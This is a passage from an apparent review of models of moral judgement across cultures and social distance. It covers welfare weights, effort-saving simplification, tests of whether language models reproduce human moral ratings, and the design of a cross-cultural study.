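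This approach could explain why two people disagree about who caused an outcome even if both care equally about everyone involved. It does not specify how much weight a person gives to the welfare of a sister or a stranger, and it draws on a theory that has since lost much of its support. A modeller could keep the idea that closeness changes how people picture a case, but would need new evidence about what changes.

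### Merging people to save effort

A recent theory gives a different reason why people might picture some patients less precisely, which is that detail takes effort. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a moral situation as a network in which each point is someone who matters morally, and a line connects two people if what happens to one can affect the other. An ideal decision-maker would consider every person and follow the consequences of each possible act indefinitely, but real decision-makers simplify because they have limited time and memory.

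One way to simplify is to merge several people into a single unit. The decision-maker must then treat everyone in that unit in the same way. Another is to stop following the consequences after a certain number of steps. Kanwal and colleagues express the cost of thinking as

cost = c₁b + c₂bH^p

where b is the number of units plus the number of connections between them, H is the number of steps followed, and p is at least 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the cost of picturing the situation and of working through it. Suppose that both constants and p are 1, that the patients do not affect each other, and that the decision-maker can afford a cost of 30. She can follow ten separate people for two steps, or two merged units for fourteen.

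For example, suppose Ana must decide who among her brother and nine strangers gets a drug that takes ten steps to work. The drug raises a patient's welfare by 2, but lowers it by 3 in anyone who is allergic. Her brother and three of the strangers are allergic. The best plan is to treat the other six strangers, for a total gain of 12, but Ana can't track ten people separately over ten steps. If she keeps her brother separate and merges the strangers, she has to treat all nine of them or none. She treats all nine, because the gain of 12 exceeds the loss of 9. Three strangers therefore have a reaction that her brother is spared, although she values all ten people equally.

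The ideal welfare function does not favour people close to the decision-maker. It adds up a value for each person's condition and a value for each connection between two people, and these values are the same whoever is deciding. A connection term might count it as bad to separate a mother and child, but it would carry the same weight whether the mother or a passer-by was deciding. By contrast, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' α_ij depends on who the decision-maker, i, is. Time is the only kind of distance that reduces value in the ideal function, since welfare counts for less the further in the future it occurs.

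Merging also doesn't reduce anyone's value. It only shrinks the range of available plans, so nine merged strangers still count as nine people when the decision-maker compares plans. In the switch dilemma, a decision-maker who merges all six strangers into one unit can't pull the lever, because that would treat one of them differently from the rest. Most people do pull it, so in this model they must picture at least two units, one for each track.

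Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the theory with an invented online community of two extremists, two moderates and a person who connects them. A moderator can penalise the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Penalising all three looks better over two steps, but the connector's resentment later spreads through the network, so penalising only the extremists is better in the long run. A moderator who merges the connector with the extremists can't choose the better policy, however far ahead he looks. Merging the two extremists with each other, and the two moderates with each other, doesn't make his policy any worse.

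Kanwal and colleagues worked out this one example but did not fit the model to anyone's judgements, so no human data support the theory. They also do not explain why people would merge others by closeness. In the drug example, Ana would do better to put the four allergic people in one unit and the other six in another, which also takes two units and achieves the full gain of 12. A decision-maker who used her effort efficiently would group people by what they need, which would put Ana's brother in the same unit as three strangers.

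Closeness could still affect merging if Ana knows about her brother's allergy but would have to look up everyone else's. The present model leaves this out because it assumes that the decision-maker knows how every act affects every person. To make it a model of psychological distance, researchers would need to change it so that telling strangers apart takes more effort than telling relatives apart.

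Kanwal and colleagues come closest to modelling distance in their sketch of care ethics, which emphasises particular relationships. A decision-maker using this strategy considers only the people within a few links of a central person and the connections between them, which is close to giving everyone else a weight of zero. The links represent influence rather than affection, so a disliked colleague may be nearer than a beloved aunt abroad. Kanwal and colleagues describe their sketches of ethical theories as caricatures.

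### An experiment to separate the two approaches

If Ana treats her brother better than a stranger, she may give the stranger less weight, or she may have thought of the stranger only as one of many people. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving each participant several versions of the drug problem, with a close friend among the patients and a strict time limit.

| Version | If strangers count for less | If people merge strangers |
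|---|---|---|
| One dose, and a friend and one stranger who need it equally | The friend usually gets it | Neither has an advantage |
| Nine strangers, three of them allergic | Mistakes about individual strangers, which become rare when the stakes rise | The same treatment for all nine, even when the stakes rise |
| The same nine, with the allergic ones listed separately | Little change | The mistakes mostly disappear |

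The first version tests welfare weight most cleanly because picturing two people takes hardly any effort. In the second version, mistakes about strangers would not be enough to show that participants had merged them, because a weighting model also predicts mistakes. A small weight brings the value of the right choice close to that of the wrong one. With Ana's weights, she would withhold the drug from an allergic brother 68 per cent of the time and from an allergic stranger in her own group 57 per cent of the time. If the harm were ten times as great, the figures would be over 99 per cent and 95 per cent. But someone who had merged the nine strangers would still treat them all if the benefits rose in proportion.

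The time limit matters because people may think harder when more is at stake, and so picture more individuals. Researchers should also describe the friend's allergy as briefly as the strangers', so that extra detail does not favor the friend.

Both explanations may be right. Someone who cares little about strangers has little reason to tell them apart, so a low weight could cause merging. In that case, participants who favoured the friend most strongly in the first version should make the most mistakes about strangers in the second. The separate list should also reduce those mistakes without changing who gets the single dose.

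### Cultural weights and cultural groupings

The weighting approach can represent culture as the average weight a group gives to each principle. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others regard it as a duty. Their model would give societies that regard it as a duty a higher average weight on kin, while still allowing individuals to differ. Culture could also affect which relationships count. Two societies might give the same weight to kin, but only one might count a godparent as kin.

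These averages allow the effect of closeness to vary between countries, which a single bias towards inaction does not. A higher average weight on kin could help explain why Chinese students gave more than French students to the closest person but not to the person at position 10. Researchers would have to estimate the weight on self at the same time, because raising one weight leaves less for the others.

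In a representation model, culture could influence which people someone merges into a single unit. People in one country might think of a mother's brother and a father's brother as separate units with different duties, while people in another think of both as uncles. Kanwal and colleagues argue that people with the same values can disagree because they spend their limited effort on different distinctions, though they accept that some disagreements are about values. They also argue that cultural change can reduce the effort moral thinking requires, for example through institutions that take over part of it.

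The two approaches can explain the same national result in different ways. The Indonesian villagers shared about as much with people far down their lists as with those near the top, but gave more to the needy. In a weighting model, they may put a large weight on all people and a small one on kin, and give more to the needy because a gift does more good for someone who has little. In a representation model, they may sort people by need and hardly distinguish them by relationship. Telling the villagers more about each person's relationship to them should make their sharing depend more on closeness if the representation model is right, but should make little difference if the weighting model is right.

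## Language models as stand-ins for human moral judgement

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, lacks the parts that researchers chose and can inspect in the models described so far, such as a weight on kin or a list of sacred values. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next, and it writes an answer by drawing one word after another from those estimates. Given a moral case and a rating scale, it returns a number, as a study participant would. If its ratings matched people's in every country and at every psychological distance, it would model the effects of both culture and closeness without researchers having to specify them.

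### Why the idea looked promising

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, an early program trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly by educated people in the United States. General-purpose models later did well without this training. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 464 short moral scenarios that psychologists had already tested on people, and its ratings had a correlation of .95 with the human averages.

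Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, discuss this result and a more ambitious program called Centaur. Centaur's developers further trained a general model, Llama-3.1 70B, on about ten million responses from 160 psychological experiments. They claim that it can predict behaviour in any experiment a researcher can put into words. A reliable program like this would save the cost of recruiting participants, and a modeller could use it to fill gaps in the human data, such as how Indonesians judge a crime by a cousin.

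### What an average leaves out

Suppose people rate a wrong at 80 when a stranger commits it and at 60 when a relative does, while a language model rates it at 70 both times. The averages match, but the model's ratings don't show the effect of closeness. Matching the structure of people's judgements is harder than matching their averages. The model's ratings must change when people's ratings do, vary as much from person to person, and be related to each other in the same way.

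High correlations can also be easy to achieve. Schröder and colleagues had 374 Americans and four models rate 30 of the 464 scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Each model's ratings had a correlation of at least .97 with the human averages. But every scenario was clearly good or bad, with a human average at least 1.9 points from zero. A program that gave every good deed a 3 and every bad deed a −3 would have reached a correlation of .99.

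The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario, sometimes only one letter, to give it a very different meaning. Half the participants rated the originals and half rated the new versions. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Original | New version | People: original, new | GPT-4o-mini: original, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
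| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip | With a blade of grass | −1.96, −1.10 | −3.58, −3.56 |

People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. On the new versions, the models' correlations with people's ratings fell to between .46 and .64.

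Part of that fall comes from the new scenarios. Many were odd rather than good or bad, people disagreed more about them, and the average human ratings bunched near the middle, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. This problem does not affect the sizes of the shifts. The evidence is also weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. Ratings of the old and new versions correlated at .80 for Llama and .83 for Centaur, against .54 for people, but the models' differences from people were not significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate analysis, though, found that one regression line could not describe people and either model together. Centaur did hardly better than the Llama model it came from, so training on psychological experiments seems to have made little difference here.

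Experimenters studying psychological distance often change only a word or two, for example by replacing "a stranger" with "your sister". A model that gives nearly the same rating to shaming and shaving may also fail to detect that change.

### The argument over Centaur

No one seems to have replied directly to Schröder and colleagues, but there is some evidence in Centaur's favour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a test by Centaur's developers using the two-step task, in which participants choose repeatedly between options whose chances of giving a reward keep changing. Some people plan ahead, while others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time. When Centaur made its own choices, its simulated participants divided into planners and repeaters in roughly the same proportions as people. This is better evidence than matching the average would be, because the average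 describes a mixture of strategies that few people use. However, the task involves no moral judgement.

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts some behaviour but deny that it explains any. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) points out that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, which is to continue a text. It can therefore predict only behaviour that stays the same when an experiment is put into words. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could in principle fit data that did not come from people.

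A modeller who only needs to know how many people would pull the lever in a trolley problem can use a good predictor without understanding it. Finding out whether people refuse because the man on the side track is a friend or because they dislike intervening requires something like the separate weights in Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine.

Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no efficient method can use observations alone to find a program that responds like people to every possible input. The proof implies that language models must fail somewhere, but not that they fail often on moral cases, and it applies equally to other programs that learn from data. A more practical objection, taken from Harding and colleagues, is that researchers cannot know whether a simulation is right about a new case until they have asked people, and by then they no longer need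 the simulation.

### Language, country and people

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by how far their nine preferences in the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas are from those of all human respondents combined. A model could get a perfect score by giving the world average for every country, so a good score doesn't show that the model captures cultural differences.

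Researchers who study culture may change the language of a model's prompt, name a country in it, or try to match the particular people who answered a survey. These three methods are easy to confuse. If the prompt is in Arabic, it is unclear whether the answer should describe Algerians or Saudis. Even if the prompt names Algeria, the answer could describe Algerian students or farmers.

Early work concentrated on language. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) summarises a study that put crash dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages and found that most models agreed only weakly with the preferences of the corresponding countries. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why answers change with language, testing 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper's revised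 version includes models from 2026. One of its four sets of dilemmas, UniMoral, has separate answers from speakers of each language, so the judgements used as correct answers did not need translating.

The average F1 score for agreement on UniMoral, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models may know less about the moral views of Hindi speakers than of English speakers, or they may handle Hindi less well, and it is not possible to tell which from these scores. On another set of dilemmas, which came from China and used Chinese people's judgements as the correct answers, the models scored highest in Russian (0.51) and higher in English than in Chinese. If reading dilemmas in a language made the models judge more like its speakers, they should have scored highest in Chinese.

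Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its answers. A second language model sorted these reasons by ethical theory. Reasons about consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where reasons about duty were. An expert checked 40 of these classifications, all in English or Hindi, so the results for the other four languages are less certain. For UniMoral, the researchers also had questionnaires about the respondents' values, but how much respondents valued care for others did not reliably predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

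A model may be trained on local material and still not produce local judgements. Farid and colleagues could search the training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that matched its answers. Most of the matching web pages were in the same language as the answer, including 89 per cent for Chinese. Only about 3 per cent of the words in the English answers overlapped with the matching passages, so the model was not simply copying. These matches make it less likely that the similar reasoning in different languages comes from the same English pages, though they do not prove that any page influenced an answer.

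### Ninety societies and four recent models

The most thorough comparison by country concerns everyday behaviour rather than moral dilemmas. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. They gave four models the name of a society and asked for its average rating of each combination, on a scale of −2.5 to 2.5.

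| Model | Size of differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error in a society's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 0.85 |

The second column shows that the models made societies look too similar. Where the survey found a gap of 1.6 points between two societies, a typical model would put them only about 0.75 apart, even if it got the order right. The correlations in the third column show that it often got the order wrong. Smaller gaps alone would not explain those correlations, since a model that halved every true gap would still have a correlation of 1.

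GPT-5's predicted differences between societies are about half the true size, but doubling them would make the predictions less accurate. The predicted and true differences correlate at only .27, which means that most of the variation in the model's answers is unrelated to the variation between the societies. The most accurate correction would therefore be to halve the predicted differences again. Errors in the survey explain little of this mismatch. After correcting for them and for the models' own inconsistency, Eriksson and colleagues still found average correlations of only .26 to .40.

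They then varied the language and the population separately. For 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios, they used the local language of the survey instead of English. Correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the differences between societies grew but were still too small. When they combined four societies with four languages, the added variation improved the match with the survey in two models but not in the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because the survey used the same Arabic text in both. None of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

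Most of the people surveyed were students, so the models might have been describing the general public correctly. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about students in 54 societies. Its answers changed, but their correlation with the students' ratings rose only from .28 to .30.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. When the same answers were compared with real people's survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. Describing a model as having American values therefore hides the fact that its answers for Americans are inaccurate.

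The models captured differences between societies best for kissing and flirting, and badly for ordinary acts such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. If so, a language model may well have learned that many Hindus regard cows as sacred, which someone would have to enter into MoralDM by hand. It may have learned much less about how villagers in West Sumatra share a windfall, which few people have written about.

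Surveys of broader values show similar problems. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models answering as a "typical person" were placed among Catholic European countries on a map of the world's cultural values. Naming a country moved their answers towards that country's, but not far enough, and the answers varied less than those of real people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) varies the language and the sentence "You are from China" separately, and reports that US values persist in Chinese models.

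A model's position on a cultural map is uncertain. Nguyen (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that changing only the tone of a prompt could move a model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries on the map. If translation makes a polite question blunter, a researcher might mistake the effect of tone for an effect of culture.

### Closeness to the wrongdoer

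The studies of closeness use different cases and mostly older models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models short cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The crime is an assault, a fraud or a burglary at one of four levels of severity, which for assault range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. Each case ends by asking whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" Different wordings brought the total to 1,296 prompts.

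All six models answered yes more often when the crime was serious and less often when the offender was close to the witness. The effect of closeness depended on the question. The models answered yes about half the time on average when asked whether people report offenders, and much less often for relatives than for strangers. They answered yes more than nine times in ten when asked whether reporting is right or whether "you" report, and closeness made little difference. They also used more words about loyalty, such as "betraying", when predicting what people do.

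A single closeness parameter for each model could not describe these results. A researcher who asked a model only what it would do might conclude that family ties have no effect on its answers, while one who asked it what people do might conclude that they have a large effect.

The wording may also explain the gap. The offender is a relative of "someone" who witnesses the crime, but the last question is what "you" would do. If a model takes "you" to mean itself, the offender is not its relative, so family loyalty does not apply. Changing "their brother" to "your brother" would test whether this matters.

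The human evidence is limited. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and all four agreed on 61 per cent of them. The models' predictions correlated with the annotators' answers at .74 or higher, but the annotators said whether someone should report the crime, while the models predicted whether people would. The paper describes the annotators in one place as hired and in another as members of the research team. Its limitations section states that it has no human responses to check the predictions against. The findings therefore describe a difference between a model's own answers, not how accurately it predicts what people would do.

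The study also examined only the witness's closeness to the wrongdoer. The prompts did not specify how close the witness was to the person who was beaten, defrauded or burgled, so the results provide no evidence about welfare weights for victims. The prompts were in English and did not name a country, so it is unclear whether the models would predict the same loyalty in Korea as in Britain.

### Closeness to the victim

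Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied who needs help. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. In the close version, the hostages are "your family". The researchers tested 22 models, asking about each version 60 times with different question forms and answer orders, and calculated

shift = P(break the rule | close victim) − P(break the rule | original victim)

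Other versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, and still others described the victims' suffering vividly. Most of the shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15. Averaged over all the models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect and closeness the smallest.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found the reverse order. Closeness raised the probability of breaking the rule by 0.122, vivid suffering by 0.105 and explicit benefits by 0.083. The models therefore reproduced the direction of all three effects but not their relative strength.

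A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers in the same cases as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority view on 13 of the 20 original dilemmas and Llama-3.1-70B on only 9, yet Llama's shifts in response to closeness correlated more strongly with people's (.43 against .28). These correlations are too uncertain to rank the two models, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation must be about .45 to be clearly different from zero. The human shifts are uncertain too, since only about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma. The margin of error for a single shift is roughly 12 percentage points, as large as the average effect of closeness.

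A more basic limitation of the design is that the close person always benefits when the decision-maker breaks the rule. Closeness, suffering and explicit benefits all shifted the models' responses in the same direction, so any extra reason to act might have had a similar effect. Researchers would also need versions in which breaking the rule harms the close person, just as a friend could be on either track in the trolley problem.

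Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to adjust the effect. While a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the activations for the close version of a dilemma, subtracted those for the original and averaged the results over many dilemmas to get a direction s. They then changed the activations h during new dilemmas to

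h + αs

and rescaled the result to its original length. A negative α weakened the effect of closeness, and a positive one strengthened it. This gives a language model something like a parameter for closeness, but they tested the method only on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 dilemmas. Nobody has yet estimated α from human answers, as researchers do with social discounting's k, and the direction s may include more than closeness.

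### Hearing about a wrong at second hand

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, examined the motives behind a judgement and a form of distance from the event. They reanalysed German data on a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is cheating a health insurer. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6. Five language models did the same, each answering as 200 invented people for every version of the story. The table shows how much each rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

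| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated a doctor who reported the fraud more favourably. But people did not see the doctor as any more helpful and suspected more hostility, whereas in the models' ratings the report was a sign of wanting to help. People who suspected hostility rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Stretching or shifting the models' ratings to match the human averages would not remove these differences.

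The study also has a clear example of a misleading correlation. Llama-3.1-8B rated the character of the silent doctor (4.09) and the doctor who went to the newspaper (4.08) almost identically, yet its four average character ratings had a correlation of .92 with people's.

The human data come from two samples. In the first, 125 people read a version of the scenario in which a member of their own team had recently committed the fraud. In the second, 742 people read a version in which they had only heard about the fraud, and it had happened some time ago. The second group gave the doctor 0.34 points less credit for acting from duty. The models' ratings changed by between −0.06 and 0.07 points across the same two versions.

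The difference between the human groups may have little to do with distance, because people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The first group came through a university mailing list and the website of a popular psychology magazine, and the second through an online panel. Their average ages were 34 and 49, and 30 per cent of the first group were students, compared with 6 per cent of the second. Any of these differences could have produced the gap. The second-hand version also set the fraud further in the past, so the wording changed two things at once.

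Wu and Dreher gave the models invented respondents who roughly matched each sample in age, gender and share of students. The models should have reproduced the gap if it came from the wording or from these characteristics, but they could not have done so if it came from something the prompts left out, such as what kind of person answers a survey on a psychology website. To find out whether the wording caused the gap, researchers would have to randomly assign people from a single sample to the two versions.

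Invented respondents are also an unreliable way to add human variety. In Wu and Dreher's study, changing a respondent's age, gender or student status hardly affected the answers. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* cites the opposite problem in crash dilemmas, where describing a respondent's characteristics, especially political ones, changed the models' decisions more than those characteristics change people's. Generating more answers does not help either, because they all come from the same system.

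### Old tests and newer models

Language models change so quickly that a result may describe a version that few people still use.

| Test | Models |
|---|---|
| Reworded scenarios (Schröder and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B, Centaur |
| Six languages (Farid and colleagues) | 13 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2, Mistral, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families |
| Ninety societies (Eriksson and colleagues) | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
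| Closeness to the wrongdoer (*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Closeness to the victim (Sauter and Schirmer) | 22 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B |
| First-hand and second-hand reports (Wu and Dreher) | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-120b |

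Companies have released newer models than any of these. The rewording results are the most likely to be out of date, since Schröder and colleagues note that larger models now make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of their scenarios on newer models. The results on culture may hold for longer, because GPT-5.4 represented differences between societies no better than the older GPT-5.

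Sauter and Schirmer found that newer versions of Llama and DeepSeek were more sensitive to context, including closeness, than older versions, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive. It would therefore be risky to assume that newer models respond to closeness more as people do. A modeller who relied on one would have to check it against human answers again after every update.

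None of these tests varied closeness and country together, so there is no evidence that a language model can predict whether people in Guangzhou give a cousin more moral weight than people in Lyon do. Schröder and colleagues suggest using language models to try out and refine experimental materials before recruiting participants. For example, if a model's answer changes when "a man" is replaced with "a stranger", the researcher can ask a few people whether they read the two versions differently.

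## What a model of both culture and distance would have to contain

A model of both culture and distance needs at least two numbers for each group of people: how quickly their concern falls with social distance and how reluctant they are to act. Two groups can differ on both numbers and still give identical answers to the usual dilemmas, so a researcher who collects only those answers would conclude that the groups are alike.

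### Two groups that give the same answer

Give each patient in a sacrificial dilemma the weight

w(N) = 1 / (1 + kN)

where N is the patient's rank on the decision-maker's list of close people, as in research on social discounting. The value of acting is then

U = (total weight of those who are saved) − (total weight of those who die) − b

where b is an action bias, which has much the same effect as the shifted starting point in Psychological Value Theory. The S-shaped choice equation turns U into the probability that someone acts. A single k replaces the several welfare weights that the learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model has to work out.

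Suppose group A has a k of 0.05 and a b of 0, while group B has a k of 0.02 and a b of 0.857. Someone can save five people at about rank 50 by sacrificing one other person at the same rank. In group A, each of the six has a weight of 1 / 3.5 = 0.286, so U is 1.429 − 0.286 = 1.143. In group B, each has a weight of 0.5, so U is 2.5 − 0.5 − 0.857 = 1.143. The model therefore predicts that 76 per cent of people in each group will act.

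The two groups arrive at the same 76 per cent for different reasons. People in group B care 1.75 times as much about strangers as people in group A do, but they dislike intervening, which people in group A do not mind. A million more answers to the same dilemma would make the percentage more precise but would not reveal this difference.

If the person who dies is a sister at rank 1, her weight is 0.952 in group A and 0.980 in group B, which gives U values of 0.476 and 0.663. The model now predicts different rates of action for the two groups, 62 per cent in group A and 66 per cent in group B.

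This is the problem of identifiability. The first dilemma provides one equation for two unknowns, and every pair of values with

b = 4 / (1 + 50k) − 1.143

fits it perfectly, including a k of 0.03 with a b of 0.457. The dilemma with the sister adds a second equation, but even that is not quite enough. Group A's two percentages also fit a k of 0.4 with a b of −0.952, which would describe people who care very little about strangers and are eager to intervene. Researchers need a further case to rule this out, such as one stranger's life against another's, where the weights cancel and U is simply −b.

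Varying the number of strangers would also separate b from the weights, but only if everyone chooses equally consistently. Many models multiply U by a further parameter, β, which is low for people who answer erratically. Dilemmas about people at rank 50 then reveal only β times their weight, which leaves the same ambiguity between indifference and carelessness as in the Moral Machine data. Comparing two distances solves this, because β cancels out of the ratio

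w(50) / w(1) = (1 + k) / (1 + 50k)

The ratio is 0.30 in group A and 0.51 in group B, and each value corresponds to one k.

### Choosing cases that tell the groups apart

The table gives the model's predictions for five cases. All the strangers are at rank 50.

| Who dies if the decision-maker acts | Who lives | Group A acts | Group B acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger | Five strangers | 76% | 76% |
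| Sister | Five strangers | 62% | 66% |
| One stranger | Another stranger | 50% | 30% |
| One stranger | Sister | 66% | 41% |
| Sister | One stranger | 34% | 21% |

Putting the sister on the side track, as in the second row, is the most obvious way to add closeness to the trolley problem, but it produces only a four-point difference between the groups. With one answer from each person, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Letting people save the sister by sacrificing a stranger, as in the fourth row, produces a 25-point difference, and about 60 people in each group would be enough. The difference is larger because Group A's steeper discounting and its willingness to intervene both favour saving her, whereas in the second row they have opposite effects.

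Researchers can discover such weaknesses before they recruit anyone by using parameter recovery, a check that Wilson and Collins (2019) recommend in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. The researcher chooses parameter values, simulates answers from the model, fits the model to those answers and compares the estimates with the chosen values. If the chosen values of k and b were unrelated but their estimates rise and fall together, the two parameters are trading off against each other. Redesigning the experiment can sometimes fix this. When it can't, Wilson and Collins advise reporting the trade-off so that readers don't mistake it for a fact about people.

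Some cross-cultural researchers already check whether their methods can identify the right model from simulated data. *Learning reduces ingroup bias more with perceived losses than gains across cultures* simulated 30 participants from each candidate model, including one based on closeness, and then fitted every model to each simulated dataset. It repeated this ten times to check that the right model was usually selected. Passing such a test shows only that the method works when one of the candidate models is true, and real people may not follow any of them.

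### What the data must contain, and what it costs

Every case must state how the decision-maker is related to each patient. Otherwise, as in the Moral Machine, researchers cannot measure k's effect. This makes the experiment longer. With three relations (sister, neighbour and stranger) for the person who may die and the same three for those who may live, one dilemma becomes nine. Imagining a sister's death is also more upsetting than imagining a stranger's, and some people will refuse to answer. People with a sacred value are especially likely to refuse, so leaving refusals out of the data would make a group look more willing to trade lives than it is.

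The model also needs separate inputs for the different kinds of distance. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* measured distance in time and social distance separately. Participants in Hunan, St. Louis and the Turkana region of Kenya made choices such as $100 now or $200 in a year, and $100 for themselves or $200 for a sibling. Each group had one discount rate for time and another for people. Kinship probably needs its own term too, because the Chinese students in Liu and colleagues' study were more generous than the French students only to relatives.

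The shape of the curve may also differ between groups. Liu and colleagues found that one discount function fitted their Chinese students best and a different one fitted the French. Ishii and Eisen found that adding an exponent to the usual curve improved the fit for Japanese and German participants. If two groups follow differently shaped curves, comparing their values of k can mislead, because the same k no longer implies the same concern at rank 50. A safer model would estimate a separate weight for each of a few relations in every group, then look for a curve. It would need more answers, and it couldn't predict the weight of a relation nobody had asked about.

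A model has to allow for differences between people within a group and between smaller groups within a country. Ma and colleagues tested 98 students at Zhejiang University and estimated a k of 0.044 for those who grew up in the countryside and 0.074 for those from cities. That gap of 0.030 is almost four times the gap of 0.008 that Strombach and colleagues found between students in Bonn and students at the same Chinese university. The two studies estimated k in slightly different ways, so the ratio is approximate. Still, a researcher who recruited mostly rural students in one country and urban students in another could easily mistake the difference for a national one.

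The Zhejiang students also rated how close they felt to fourteen people, including their mothers, friends and strangers, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Felt closeness therefore probably doesn't explain why rural students gave more to distant people. A study needs ratings like these to separate concern from felt distance. It also needs many choices from each person. Ma and colleagues asked for 63, nine sums of money at each of seven ranks, to estimate a curve with only two parameters.

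Researchers should find out in each community which features matter, rather than arrive with a fixed list. Bangladeshi villagers talked about need when they explained their choices, and researchers who varied only closeness would have missed it. But if each community is tested on different features, nobody can compare the weights across communities. A workable compromise is to test a core set of features in every community and add a few local ones. Interviewing people in each place takes time and skilled translators, and the core set will still reflect the assumptions of whoever chose it.

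Finally, researchers have to fit the model without some groups and then predict those groups' answers. This requires data from many groups. Adding participants from the same six countries makes those countries' parameters more precise but provides little information about how far a seventh country might differ.

### A study that could supply the data

A suitable study might cover one rural and one urban community in each of twenty countries, with 150 adults from each community. That makes 6,000 people, slightly fewer than McKee and colleagues recruited in six countries, but recruiting them in forty places, many far from a university, would be much more expensive.

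Interviewers would first ask a few dozen people in each community about real occasions when they had to decide whom to help. From their answers, the researchers would choose two local features to add to the core. Each participant would then name a close relative, a neighbour and a slight acquaintance, and say how close they felt to each and how badly off each was. Using real people avoids assuming that "cousin" means the same thing everywhere.

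The main part would use the five cases in the table, sometimes replacing the sister with the neighbour or the acquaintance. The wording and the amount of detail would stay the same, because vivid descriptions change people's judgements on their own. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read that the accident happens tomorrow, and the other half that it happens next year. Other versions would vary the distance in kilometres but not the patients' nationality or the chance of a successful rescue. Some cases would involve small harms instead of deaths, so that people who refuse to trade lives could still show how much closeness matters to them.

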